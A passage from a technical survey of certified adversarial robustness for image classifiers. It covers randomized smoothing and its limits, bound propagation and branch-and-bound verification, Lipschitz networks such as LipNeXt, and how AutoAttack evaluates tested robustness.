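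### Larger radii and lower accuracy

Raising σ lifts the ceiling, but it doesn't always increase the radius for a given image, because the radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ and more noise also lowers $p_A$. If an image's noisy copies agree 99% of the time, doubling σ leaves the radius unchanged when agreement falls to about 88%, and shrinks it when agreement falls further.

In the 2019 ImageNet experiments, adding noise to certify larger radii was a bad trade for most images. Raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1.0 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 57% to 44%. The classifier with σ = 0.5 certified more images than the one with σ = 1.0 at every listed radius up to 1.5, where it certified 29% against 26%. The classifier with σ = 1.0 certified more only at 2.0, a radius too large for the σ = 0.5 classifier to certify.

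Denoising reduces this trade-off but doesn't remove it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested the method of Carlini and colleagues at higher noise levels on 250 ImageNet images. The share of images classified correctly with a certificate of any size was 62.0% at σ = 1.0, 38.4% at 1.5 and 26.8% at 2.0. The paper's own method feeds information from the input into the denoising over many steps, and keeps the guarantee by accounting for how much of that information it uses. This raised the share at σ = 2.0 to 32.0%, far below the classifier's 88.6% accuracy on clean images.

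At that noise level, the older method's accuracy without certificates was 46.8%, about 20 points above its certified share. In the cases that make up this gap, the right label was presumably often the most common prediction, but sampling could not confirm that it had a majority.

The damage can also be uneven across labels. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) studies how smoothing changes decision regions, the parts of image space in which a classifier gives a particular label. Suppose one of two labels occupies a ball of radius $r$ and the other fills the rest of the space. In $d$ dimensions, nearly all noisy copies of an image lie about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from it. Once $\sigma$ exceeds about $r/\sqrt{d}$, most copies of even the central image land outside the ball, so the smoothed classifier never returns the ball's label.

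Combined with the sample ceiling of 3.8σ for 100,000 copies, this means the certified radius for the ball can't exceed about $3.8r/\sqrt{d}$, which is around 1% of $r$ for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. In the paper's analysis, cone-shaped regions behave similarly. As σ increases, the certified radius first grows and then falls to zero, and it reaches zero at a lower σ when the cone is narrower.

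Real networks don't have decision regions shaped like balls or cones, so these calculations show a mechanism but not how large the effect is in practice. The paper's experiments do show a matching pattern, in which the average certified radius rose with σ up to a point between 0.5 and 1.0 and then fell. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) also cites shrinking decision boundaries as a cause of unequal accuracy between classes. A single accuracy figure would hide this if, for example, a traffic-sign classifier stayed accurate on common signs but became less accurate on rare ones.

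### What an ℓ2 radius guarantees for every pixel

Researchers often test ImageNet models at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Changing each of an image's $d$ pixel values by $\epsilon$ produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius $R$ covers ℓ∞ budgets only up to $R/\sqrt{d}$.

For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.33/255, a third of one intensity level. Covering 4/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1.

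A radius of 6.1 is out of reach for the methods described so far. With 100,000 copies, it requires σ of at least 1.6 even if every vote agrees. At σ = 2.0, about 99.9% of an image's copies would need to agree. In tests by Shpilevskiy and colleagues at that noise level, no method certified more than 32.0% of the images at any radius, however small.

A given radius allows a larger change per value in a smaller image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers about 2.3 levels per value, seven times as much as on ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius after fine-tuning.

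### The impossibility results of 2020

Three papers from 2020 showed that no choice of noise, Gaussian or otherwise, avoids the loss for ℓ∞ attacks in high dimensions, at least for certificates of the standard kind.

A simple argument shows why. Let the noise in each pixel value be an independent draw from some distribution with standard deviation σ, not necessarily a Gaussian. Consider a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all the pixel values. An attacker who adds $\epsilon$ to every value moves the sum by $d\epsilon$, while the noise makes the sum vary with a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The central limit theorem says that a sum of so many independent draws follows a bell curve very closely, whatever the individual draws look like. So the attack changes the label once $\epsilon$ exceeds about

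$$\frac{\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

which is the guarantee that Gaussian noise already provides. A certificate based only on $p_A$ has to be valid for this classifier as well. Changing the shape of the noise therefore gains almost nothing unless σ grows too.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar et al.) proves that, with independent noise, the largest certifiable radius for ℓp norms with $p > 2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/d^{\,1/2-1/p}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. For ℓ∞, this is $1/\sqrt{d}$.

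In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum and colleagues dropped the assumption of independence. They showed that, for a given margin between the top two labels, noise that protects every base classifier against ℓ∞ changes of size $\epsilon$ must have a standard deviation of order $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ in 99% of the pixel values. With enough pixels, such noise hides the image. Yang and colleagues, in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, found the same dependence on $d$ for any scheme that relies only on how often each label appears under the noise.

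These impossibility proofs apply only to certificates that use no information about the network beyond label frequencies around one image, and that must hold for every network with those frequencies. A particular network may be much more robust to ℓ∞ changes than its certificate guarantees, and a method that examines the network's weights may be able to prove it. The results also do not imply that ℓ2 certificates shrink as images get larger, since the exponent $1/2 - 1/p$ is zero for the ℓ2 norm.

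Cohen and colleagues had already argued that larger images can even help, because they remain recognisable under more noise. Their proof takes a smoothed classifier for small images and builds one for images with twice the width and height. The new base classifier averages each two-by-two block of pixels and then applies the old one. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the new smoothed classifier can use twice the noise, produce the same votes, and certify twice the ℓ2 radius.

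This is correct, but $\sqrt{d}$ has doubled as well, so higher resolution leaves the ℓ∞ guarantee, $R/\sqrt{d}$, unchanged in this construction. The construction ignores any detail the larger image adds.

With the same scaling, a CIFAR-10 certificate of 0.5 would become 3.5 at 224 by 224 pixels. ImageNet results at 3.0 are far worse than CIFAR-10 results at 0.5, but ImageNet also has a hundred times as many labels, so it's hard to say how much of the gap is due to resolution.

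### More information, or a different noise level for each image

The impossibility proofs assume that the evaluator knows only label frequencies under one noise distribution, so an evaluator who measures more can in principle certify a larger radius. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* also counts votes under a second distribution. It proves that the certified ℓ2 radius grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, which would cancel the loss in converting to ℓ∞, if the base classifier is right on essentially all noisy copies within a certain distance. That is a strong assumption for an ImageNet model under heavy noise.

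A more modest gain comes from dropping CERTIFY's conservative assumption that all the other votes went to a single class. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead estimates the probability of the runner-up class, which helps most at high noise levels, where votes spread across many classes. The method still uses only label frequencies, so the 2020 bounds fully apply to it.

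Another option is to choose σ separately for each image, because the best noise level varies widely from one image to the next. But the theorem assumes the same σ for every image within the certified radius. If the system chooses σ based on the image, an attacker's change to the image may also change σ, and the certificate then no longer holds.

Some earlier methods handled this by storing a region around each test image together with its σ. The answer for one image then depended on which images came before it, and the system couldn't process images in parallel. Other methods allowed σ to vary so little that they gained almost nothing.

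*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) certifies the choice of noise level as well as the label. One smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list and certifies that this choice does not change within a radius $R_\sigma$. A second smoothed classifier labels the image at the chosen σ and certifies the label within a radius $R_c$. The combined guarantee holds up to the smaller radius, and its failure probability is at most the sum of the two certificates' failure probabilities. Sun et al. also checked the proofs in Lean, a computer proof system.

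Their ImageNet results show what this achieves:

| | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| σ chosen for each image, classifier fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

At every radius, at least one fixed noise level does better than the adaptive system. But the adaptive system comes close to σ = 0.5 at small radii and still certifies some inputs at radius 2.0. Sun and colleagues report gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but these are relative improvements over an earlier adaptive method. In percentage points, the gains are 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8.

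### Why average certified radius misleads

Many papers reduce the certified accuracy curve to one number, the average certified radius. This is the mean radius over all test images, with any image not classified correctly counted as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) call for the field to abandon this metric in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*.

They start with a classifier that gives every image the same label. All its noisy copies agree, so it earns the largest possible radius on each image that happens to have that label and zero on the others. With $K$ equally common labels, its score is

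$$\frac{\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})}{K},$$

which grows without limit as the number of copies grows. The growth in $n$ is very slow, but such a classifier can also raise σ at no cost, since noise can't confuse it. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 2.5 and 100,000 copies, it would score about 0.95. The best score that the paper reports for a real classifier is 0.844, at σ = 1.0. Researchers usually compare methods at the same σ, which rules out this trick, but the score has other problems.

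The average certified radius can rank the same two classifiers differently depending on how many noisy copies of each image the evaluator uses. Suppose two labels are equally common and σ is 1. One classifier always gives the same label, and the other labels every image correctly with 90% of the vote. The first classifier is useless, yet it scores higher with 50 copies (0.565 to 0.544), lower with 100 (0.750 to 0.756), and higher again with 200 (0.913 to 0.909) and beyond.

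The more serious problem in practice is that the score gives too much weight to easy images. Because $\Phi^{-1}$ rises steeply near 1, raising an image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7σ to its radius. Raising a difficult image's share from 0% to 76% adds the same amount, and raising it from 0% to 49% adds nothing. A face recognition model could therefore score well without ever learning some difficult faces.

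To test whether this had distorted research, Sun and colleagues deliberately modified plain noise augmentation to favor easy images over hard ones. Partway through training, they dropped images with low vote shares. They also showed the easy images more often and searched for noise that still made the network misclassify them. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the average certified radius rose from 0.562 to 0.760, slightly above the best existing method's 0.757. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 68.7% to 59.3%.

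The existing methods show the same pattern, with gains at large radii and losses at small ones. The paper acknowledges that the gains are real, and its own modified training raised the share of images certified at a radius of 1.0 from 23.7% to 38.9%. But of the ten papers in its survey that customised a model and claimed the best results, seven based the claim on average certified radius and did not improve results at every radius.

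They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy across noise levels at each radius, as the ImageNet table near the start of this section does. When the number of copies may vary, they suggest publishing the distribution of vote shares over the test images. If one model has more images above any given vote share from 50% to 100% than another model does, it is the better model however many copies the evaluator uses.

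## What can be certified without random noise?

A certificate can also come from the network's weights, without taking votes over noisy copies of the image. Such a certificate is deterministic, as long as the software computes it correctly. It can also directly cover ℓ∞ changes, which smoothing handles badly on large images. But nearly all useful certificates of this kind come from networks trained, and often designed, to be easy to certify.

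### Passing an interval through a layer

An ℓ∞ budget lets each pixel value move within an interval, so the allowed images form a box. Interval bound propagation computes a box that must contain every possible output of the first layer, passes that box through the second layer, and continues to the final scores. If the box has centre $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, a linear layer $Wx + b$ produces values inside a new box with

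$$\text{centre } W\mu + b, \qquad \text{half-width } |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix $W$ without its minus signs. The signs drop out because the attacker can push each input in whichever direction hurts. After the linear step, most networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so the method simply applies it to both ends of each interval. The whole calculation costs about as much as two forward passes.

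Take a toy network with two inputs, where $x_1$ can lie anywhere from 0 to 2 and $x_2$ anywhere from −1 to 1. The centre is (1, 0) and both half-widths are 1. Two neurons compute

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2),$$

and the margin, which is the correct label's score minus its rival's, is $m = h_1 - h_2 + 2.1$. The label is safe if $m$ stays positive over the whole box.

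Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ have centre 1 and half-width 2, so they range from −1 to 3, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ range from 0 to 3. The lowest margin these intervals allow is $0 - 3 + 2.1 = -0.9$, so they give no certificate. But the network is robust. For $h_2$ to reach 3, $x_1$ must be 2 and $x_2$ must be −1, which makes $h_1$ equal to 1 rather than 0. $h_1$ and $h_2$ never differ by more than 2, because $z_1 - z_2 = 2x_2$ and a ReLU can't enlarge a difference, so the true minimum of $m$ is 0.1.

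The intervals don't record that $h_1$ and $h_2$ depend on the same inputs, and the resulting error compounds from layer to layer. Consider a layer that turns the pair $(a, b)$ into $\big(\tfrac{a+b}{\sqrt 2}, \tfrac{a-b}{\sqrt 2}\big)$. This layer reflects the plane, so applying it twice gives back the original pair, but each application multiplies the computed half-widths by $\sqrt 2$. After 20 such layers, with every neuron kept positive so that the ReLUs do nothing, the set of possible values is exactly the original box, but the computed box is 1,024 times as wide.

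### Linear bounds and branch and bound

CROWN, a method that bounds the network with linear functions, keeps some of the information that intervals lose. When a neuron's input $z$ can range from a negative value $l$ to a positive value $u$, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

A neuron whose interval doesn't cross zero needs no such approximation, because its ReLU either returns every input unchanged or always returns zero. CROWN then works backwards from the margin, substituting these lines layer by layer, until the lower bound is a linear function of the pixels. A linear function is easy to minimize over a box, because each pixel goes to one end of its interval.

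In the toy network, the upper line for $h_2$ is $0.75(z_2 + 1)$. Using the lower line with $\alpha = 0.75$ for $h_1$ gives

$$m \;\ge\; 0.75\,z_1 - 0.75\,(z_2 + 1) + 2.1 \;=\; 1.5\,x_2 + 1.35 \;\ge\; -0.15.$$

The input $x_1$ has cancelled out, which could not happen with intervals. A slope of $\alpha = 1$ would have given −0.4, and $\alpha = 0$ would have given −0.9, no better than the intervals. A refinement, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Here $\alpha = 0.75$ is already the best choice, but the bound still falls just short of a certificate.

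Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem into cases. If $z_2$ is negative, then $h_2 = 0$ and the margin is at least 2.1. If $z_2$ is positive, then $h_2 = z_2$, and since $h_1$ is never below $z_1$, the margin is at least $z_1 - z_2 + 2.1 = 2x_2 + 2.1$, which is at least 0.1. The margin is positive in both cases, so the label is certified, and the bound now equals the true minimum.

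The verifier α,β-CROWN does this on a large scale. It computes linear bounds on a graphics processor, picks an undecided neuron, splits it into "on" and "off" cases, and recomputes the bounds for each. The β refers to extra multipliers that include each split's assumption in the bounds. The method is complete with enough time, but $k$ undecided neurons can produce up to $2^k$ cases, which is more than $10^{15}$ for 50 neurons.

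We can see why complete verification is NP-complete by encoding a logic problem, 3-SAT, in a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$". Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, and give each clause a neuron that outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. For the example clause, that neuron is $\mathrm{ReLU}(r - p - q)$. The network's first output is one minus the sum of the clause neurons, so it equals 1 only when every clause is true. The second output adds up $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ over the variables. It is zero when every input is exactly 0 or 1 and positive otherwise, so requiring it to be zero rules out fractional values. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether some input makes the first output 1 and the second 0 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly,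 and with it every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

Particular networks may be much easier to verify than the worst case. The annual competition for verifiers includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and in 2026 four programs solved all 100.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of that contest, which α,β-CROWN won. Each question names a network, a set of allowed inputs and a time limit. A program solves it by proving that the property holds or by producing a valid counterexample. These are the winner's results on some of the vision tasks:

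| Network | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Three binary networks, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Two vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGG-16 and ResNets are standard convolutional designs. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of 32-by-32-pixel images, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes at 64 by 64.

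The first row shows that software can process a network of 138 million parameters, but it doesn't establish a certified accuracy for that network. It covers only 18 questions, ranging from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel. When few pixels can change, few neurons can switch between on and off, so even a big network becomes manageable.

In the ResNet rows, by contrast, the unsolved share is higher than it would be on ordinary test images, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed those tasks, removed the images that plain CROWN could already certify. Even so, the networks have a few million parameters, and the limit was 100 seconds per question.

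Transformers, the design behind most recent large models, are much harder to certify. The two in the contest have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and the allowed change was just 1/255. The winner still left 77 of 200 questions undecided. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the contest. The transformer task's proposers had removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed.

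Programming effort is becoming less of an obstacle. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, while the winner solved 3,164. Its developers built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

### Training a network for its bounds

A verifier can certify very little about networks trained in the usual ways, because their structure makes robustness hard to prove. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, ran α,β-CROWN on ten images for each adversarially trained network, with 1,000 seconds per image, and obtained no certificates. Ten images are too few to establish that the rate is exactly zero, but the same networks resisted strong attacks on many images, and on nearly all the handwritten digits. Adversarial training reduces the error on the altered images that the attack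 finds, but it does nothing to keep the intervals narrow or the number of undecided neurons low.

Certified training includes the bound in the training objective. For each training image, the algorithm propagates the box of allowed changes through the network, computes a lower bound on the margin against every rival label, and uses those margins in place of the network's real output. The resulting error, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}$, is at least as large as the error under any allowed attack. Reducing it pushes the weights towards values that keep the intervals narrow.

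Networks trained with linear bounds generally have lower certified accuracy than networks trained with crude intervals, even though linear bounds are tighter. Melis and colleagues cite two findings that help explain this. Tighter bounds make the objective harder to minimise because it changes abruptly as the weights change. Training on intervals, unlike training on the alternatives, also produces networks on which intervals are fairly accurate.

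Training on intervals alone is too restrictive, though, and costs a lot of ordinary accuracy. Most recent methods mix in the error under an actual attack:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}.$$

This mixture is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case error, but the certificates remain valid because a verifier produces the proof after training. When Melis and colleagues lowered $\kappa$ from 0.05 to 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered images rose throughout, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Their method, AD-CERT, also changes the attack term, so that the network learns to give attacked images the same label probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" gives the unaltered images.

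The standard test for ℓ∞ certificates is CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best certified accuracy in the comparison is 40.39%, from SortNet, which classifies 54.84% of unaltered images correctly. AD-CERT is the best of the ordinary ReLU networks, with 35.84% certified accuracy and 53.69% accuracy on unaltered images. Its teacher, which has the same architecture but no usable certificates, classifies 73.55% of unaltered images correctly. The certifiable ReLU network is therefore about 20 points less accurate on unaltered images than its teacher, and nearly two thirds of the images still have no certificate.

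SortNet limits the network's Lipschitz constant instead of propagating boxes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls such methods "the unquestioned state-of-the-art" at this budget, but they lead only there. At 2/255, AD-CERT certifies 65.08% of CIFAR-10 images and SortNet 56.94%. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, AD-CERT certifies 28.19% and SortNet 18.18%.

The verifier's time limit also affects these scores. The competition report by Ladner and colleagues describes two convolutional networks trained for 2/255, one wider than the other. The wider network was more accurate on clean images (85.37% against 83.54%) but had lower certified accuracy (60.28% against 66.04%). It may still be the more robust of the two, because α,β-CROWN, even with 1,000 seconds per image, ran out of time on 14.33% of images for the wider network and only 6.58% for the narrower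 one.

### A certificate from the margin

A Lipschitz certificate needs no search and no boxes, because it sums up the whole network in one number. Let $L$ be the network's Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm, so that a change $\delta$ to the image moves the list of scores by a distance of at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. Suppose this lowers the top label's score by $a$ and raises a rival's by $b$. Then

$$a^2 + b^2 \le L^2\|\delta\|_2^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a + b \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

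with equality when $a = b$. The rival can't catch up as long as $a + b$ is smaller than the margin $M$ between the two scores. The certified radius is therefore

$$R = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With $L = 1$, a margin of 0.4 certifies a radius of about 0.28. One forward pass gives the margin, and $L$ is the same for every image. The smoothing theorem has a 2 instead of $\sqrt 2$ because its Lipschitz bound applies to each label's value separately. For ℓ∞ changes, the divisor is $2L$, with $L$ measured in that norm.

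A margin doesn't measure robustness without $L$, since multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both by ten. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. A standard ResNet has a margin of 10.2, which an attacker can erase with a change of length 0.07. A network with $L = 1$ has a margin of only about 0.34 on the same image, but its certified radius is 0.24.

### Keeping the Lipschitz constant at 1

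Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is impractical, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU's is 1. In an ordinary network this bound is far too high. If 20 layers can each double the length of some vector, the bound is about a million, and a margin of 0.4 certifies a radius of less than a millionth. The true constant may be far lower, because the vector that one layer stretches most rarely comes out in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

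Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. An orthogonal matrix satisfies $W^\top W = I$, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Its constant is 1 in every direction, and the product of these constants stays at 1 however many layers there are. The reflecting layer that made the intervals grow 1,024-fold is orthogonal, so the ℓ2 calculation for it is exact at any depth.

The other parts of the network should preserve length too. A ReLU erases differences between negative values, which shrinks the margins. Many Lipschitz networks instead sort their values in small groups, which only rearranges them.

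An ordinary training step would make the matrices non-orthogonal. One remedy adds a penalty for departing from orthogonality, but this leaves the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Another trains an unrestricted matrix $\theta$ and uses $\exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$ in the network, which is orthogonal for every $\theta$. Convolutions are harder to handle because the operation on the whole image has to be orthogonal, not just the small grid of weights that slides over it. Several methods therefore work with the frequencies in the image, which adds computation to every layer.

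Even with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the margins may be too small for useful certificates. Networks are therefore usually trained to have larger margins. For a target radius $\varepsilon$, a common choice is to subtract $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon$ from the correct label's score before computing the error, so that the error is low only if the margin is large enough to certify that radius.

### Why standard attention has no Lipschitz bound

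In a transformer, attention replaces each image patch's list of numbers with a weighted average over all the patches. The weights depend on products between the patches, so changing the input changes both the values being averaged and their weights.

A stripped-down case shows the effect. Let there be two patches, each described by a single number, the first equal to 0 and the second to $t$. With all learned weights set to 1, the first patch's output is the average, $t/2$. If its value rises from 0 to a small $s$, its score for the second patch becomes $st$, and more of the weight shifts to $t$. The rate at which the output changes at $s = 0$ works out as

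$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{t^2}{4}.$$

This is 25.5 for $t = 10$ and about 2,500 for $t = 100$. No single number bounds it for all inputs, so the layer has no Lipschitz constant. Pixel values are limited, so a bound exists over actual images, but it can be too large to certify anything useful.

Some researchers have rescaled the products or replaced them with distances between patches. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

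### LipNeXt and the effect of size

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled Lipschitz networks up to 2 billion parameters by dropping attention and convolution. Each block multiplies the values at every image position by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them one position up, down, left or right, and multiplies again by orthogonal matrices. The shift lets neighbouring positions exchange information, and it preserves length because it only rearranges values. The paper proves that, on a single channel whose edges wrap around, a shift with an optional change of sign is the only convolution that preserves length. The block ends by taking the absolute value of some of the values, which can't increase any distance.

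Each training step moves the matrices within the set of orthogonal matrices, so they need no separate conversion. An exact step requires a matrix exponential $e^A$, which takes a lot of computation. But large networks train in small steps, for which the first few terms of the series $I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2 + \dots$ are nearly exact. Once per pass through the data, the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

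The ImageNet results, from separate networks trained for each radius, are:

| Model | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1.0 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
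| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

An ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, is enough to change one pixel value by 36 levels. At this radius, LipNeXt leads BRONet in certified accuracy by 3.6 points when both are trained on the same data, but by only half a point when BRONet also trains on images from a diffusion model, and LipNeXt is more than 20 times as large. At radius 1.0, LipNeXt has a much clearer lead of 8.2 points over LiResNet and more than twice its clean accuracy.

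Hu and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on 400 of the ImageNet classes. With 32 layers, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 22.9% at a width of 1,024 to 30.0% at a width of 4,096. The wider network has 16 times as many parameters, so each doubling of the parameters added about 1.8 points, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32, but only to 26.8% with 128. However, the paper gives 28.9% for the same 128-layer configuration in another comparison, so the benefit of depth is uncertain.

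Larger networks also need more training data to improve certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding generated images reversed this decline, and a network with 512 million parameters then reached 55.8% certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

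### The methods side by side

Smoothing still certifies far more ImageNet images at radius 1.0 than Lipschitz networks do. Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3% with smoothing in 2022, while LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. If every doubling in size kept adding 1.8 points, a Lipschitz network would need roughly 18 more doublings to match smoothing, so greater size alone is unlikely to be enough.

Hu and colleagues object that smoothing's failure probability, even at 0.1%, makes it unsuitable where security is critical. This matters if a single false certificate would be disastrous. But the deterministic method certifies fewer than a quarter of the images at this radius, and the rest have no guarantee at all. Its stronger practical advantage is that it needs only one forward pass, while smoothing needs thousands.

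No method yet gives good results for ℓ∞ changes at high resolution. Certified training has scaled to ImageNet only with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and a perturbation budget of 1/255.

| | Guarantee | Usual norm | Largest scale | Forward passes per certificate | Changes to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval and linear bounds | Deterministic, incomplete | ℓ∞ | ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, with branch and bound for the final proof | About 2 for intervals, more for linear bounds | Certified training |
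| Branch and bound | Deterministic, complete given unlimited time | ℓ∞ | 138 million parameters, on 18 questions | No fixed number; the search can take 1,000 seconds or more | None in principle, certified training in practice |
| Lipschitz networks | Deterministic, incomplete | ℓ2 | 2 billion parameters, ImageNet | 1 | Special layers, trained from scratch |
| Randomised smoothing | Probabilistic, usually with a 0.1% failure rate | ℓ2 | 857 million parameters including the denoiser, ImageNet | 10,000 to 100,000 | Any architecture, but it must handle noisy images |

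## How far apart are certified and tested robustness, and why?

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best model on the main public ranking labels 75.28% of test images correctly under attack, while the best certified model is proven to do so for 40.39%. Most of this 35-point gap seems to be a real difference between the two models, because the certified one labels only 54.84% of unaltered images correctly and can't score higher than that under attack. Under the ℓ2 norm the gap is smaller, and a larger share of it may come from proofs that understate robustness.

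### How evaluators attack a model now

Most evaluators use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein released in 2020. Two are versions of the usual attack, which takes many small gradient steps, and the other two are called FAB and Square (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, 2023). An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

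AutoAttack's gradient attacks set their step size automatically. In older attacks, the tester chose it, and a bad choice could make a weak model look robust. AutoAttack starts with large steps, then halves them when progress stalls and restarts from the most damaging image so far.

The two gradient attacks differ in what they try to increase. One uses cross-entropy, the ordinary training error, and a defence can make it fail, even by accident, by shrinking the gradient. This gradient is proportional to the probability that the model gives to wrong labels. If the correct label's score leads by 15, that probability is about $e^{-15}$, or 3 in 10 million. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves every prediction the same but lowers the probability to about $e^{-150}$, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to store. The computer then records a gradient of zero and the attack stops, although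 the model is as fragile as before.

The other gradient attack avoids this by increasing a ratio of scores:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the correct label's score, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ratio unchanged.

FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, then checks whether that change fits the budget. Square recolours random square patches, trying up to 5,000 times and keeping the changes that worsen the model's performance. Because Square doesn't use gradients, it can still fool a model whose gradients are hidden.

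A fixed set of attacks won't work against every defence, so researchers also write adaptive attacks, each built to defeat one defence. RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack but also accepts adaptive results, because it aims to show the best known robust accuracy for each model. It excludes models whose gradients are zero by design and models whose answers involve randomness, since standard attacks give unreliable results on them. The rule against randomness excludes smoothed classifiers, which is one reason certified and tested figures so rarely describe the same model.

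Attacks will miss some harmful changes, however good they become. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that attacking a ReLU classifier is NP-hard in general, so no fast attack can always succeed unless P = NP. Training a robust classifier is harder still, because the defender must find weights for which every possible change fails. The paper suggests that this imbalance explains why small tweaks to known attacks have beaten so many defences.

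### Defences that passed weak tests

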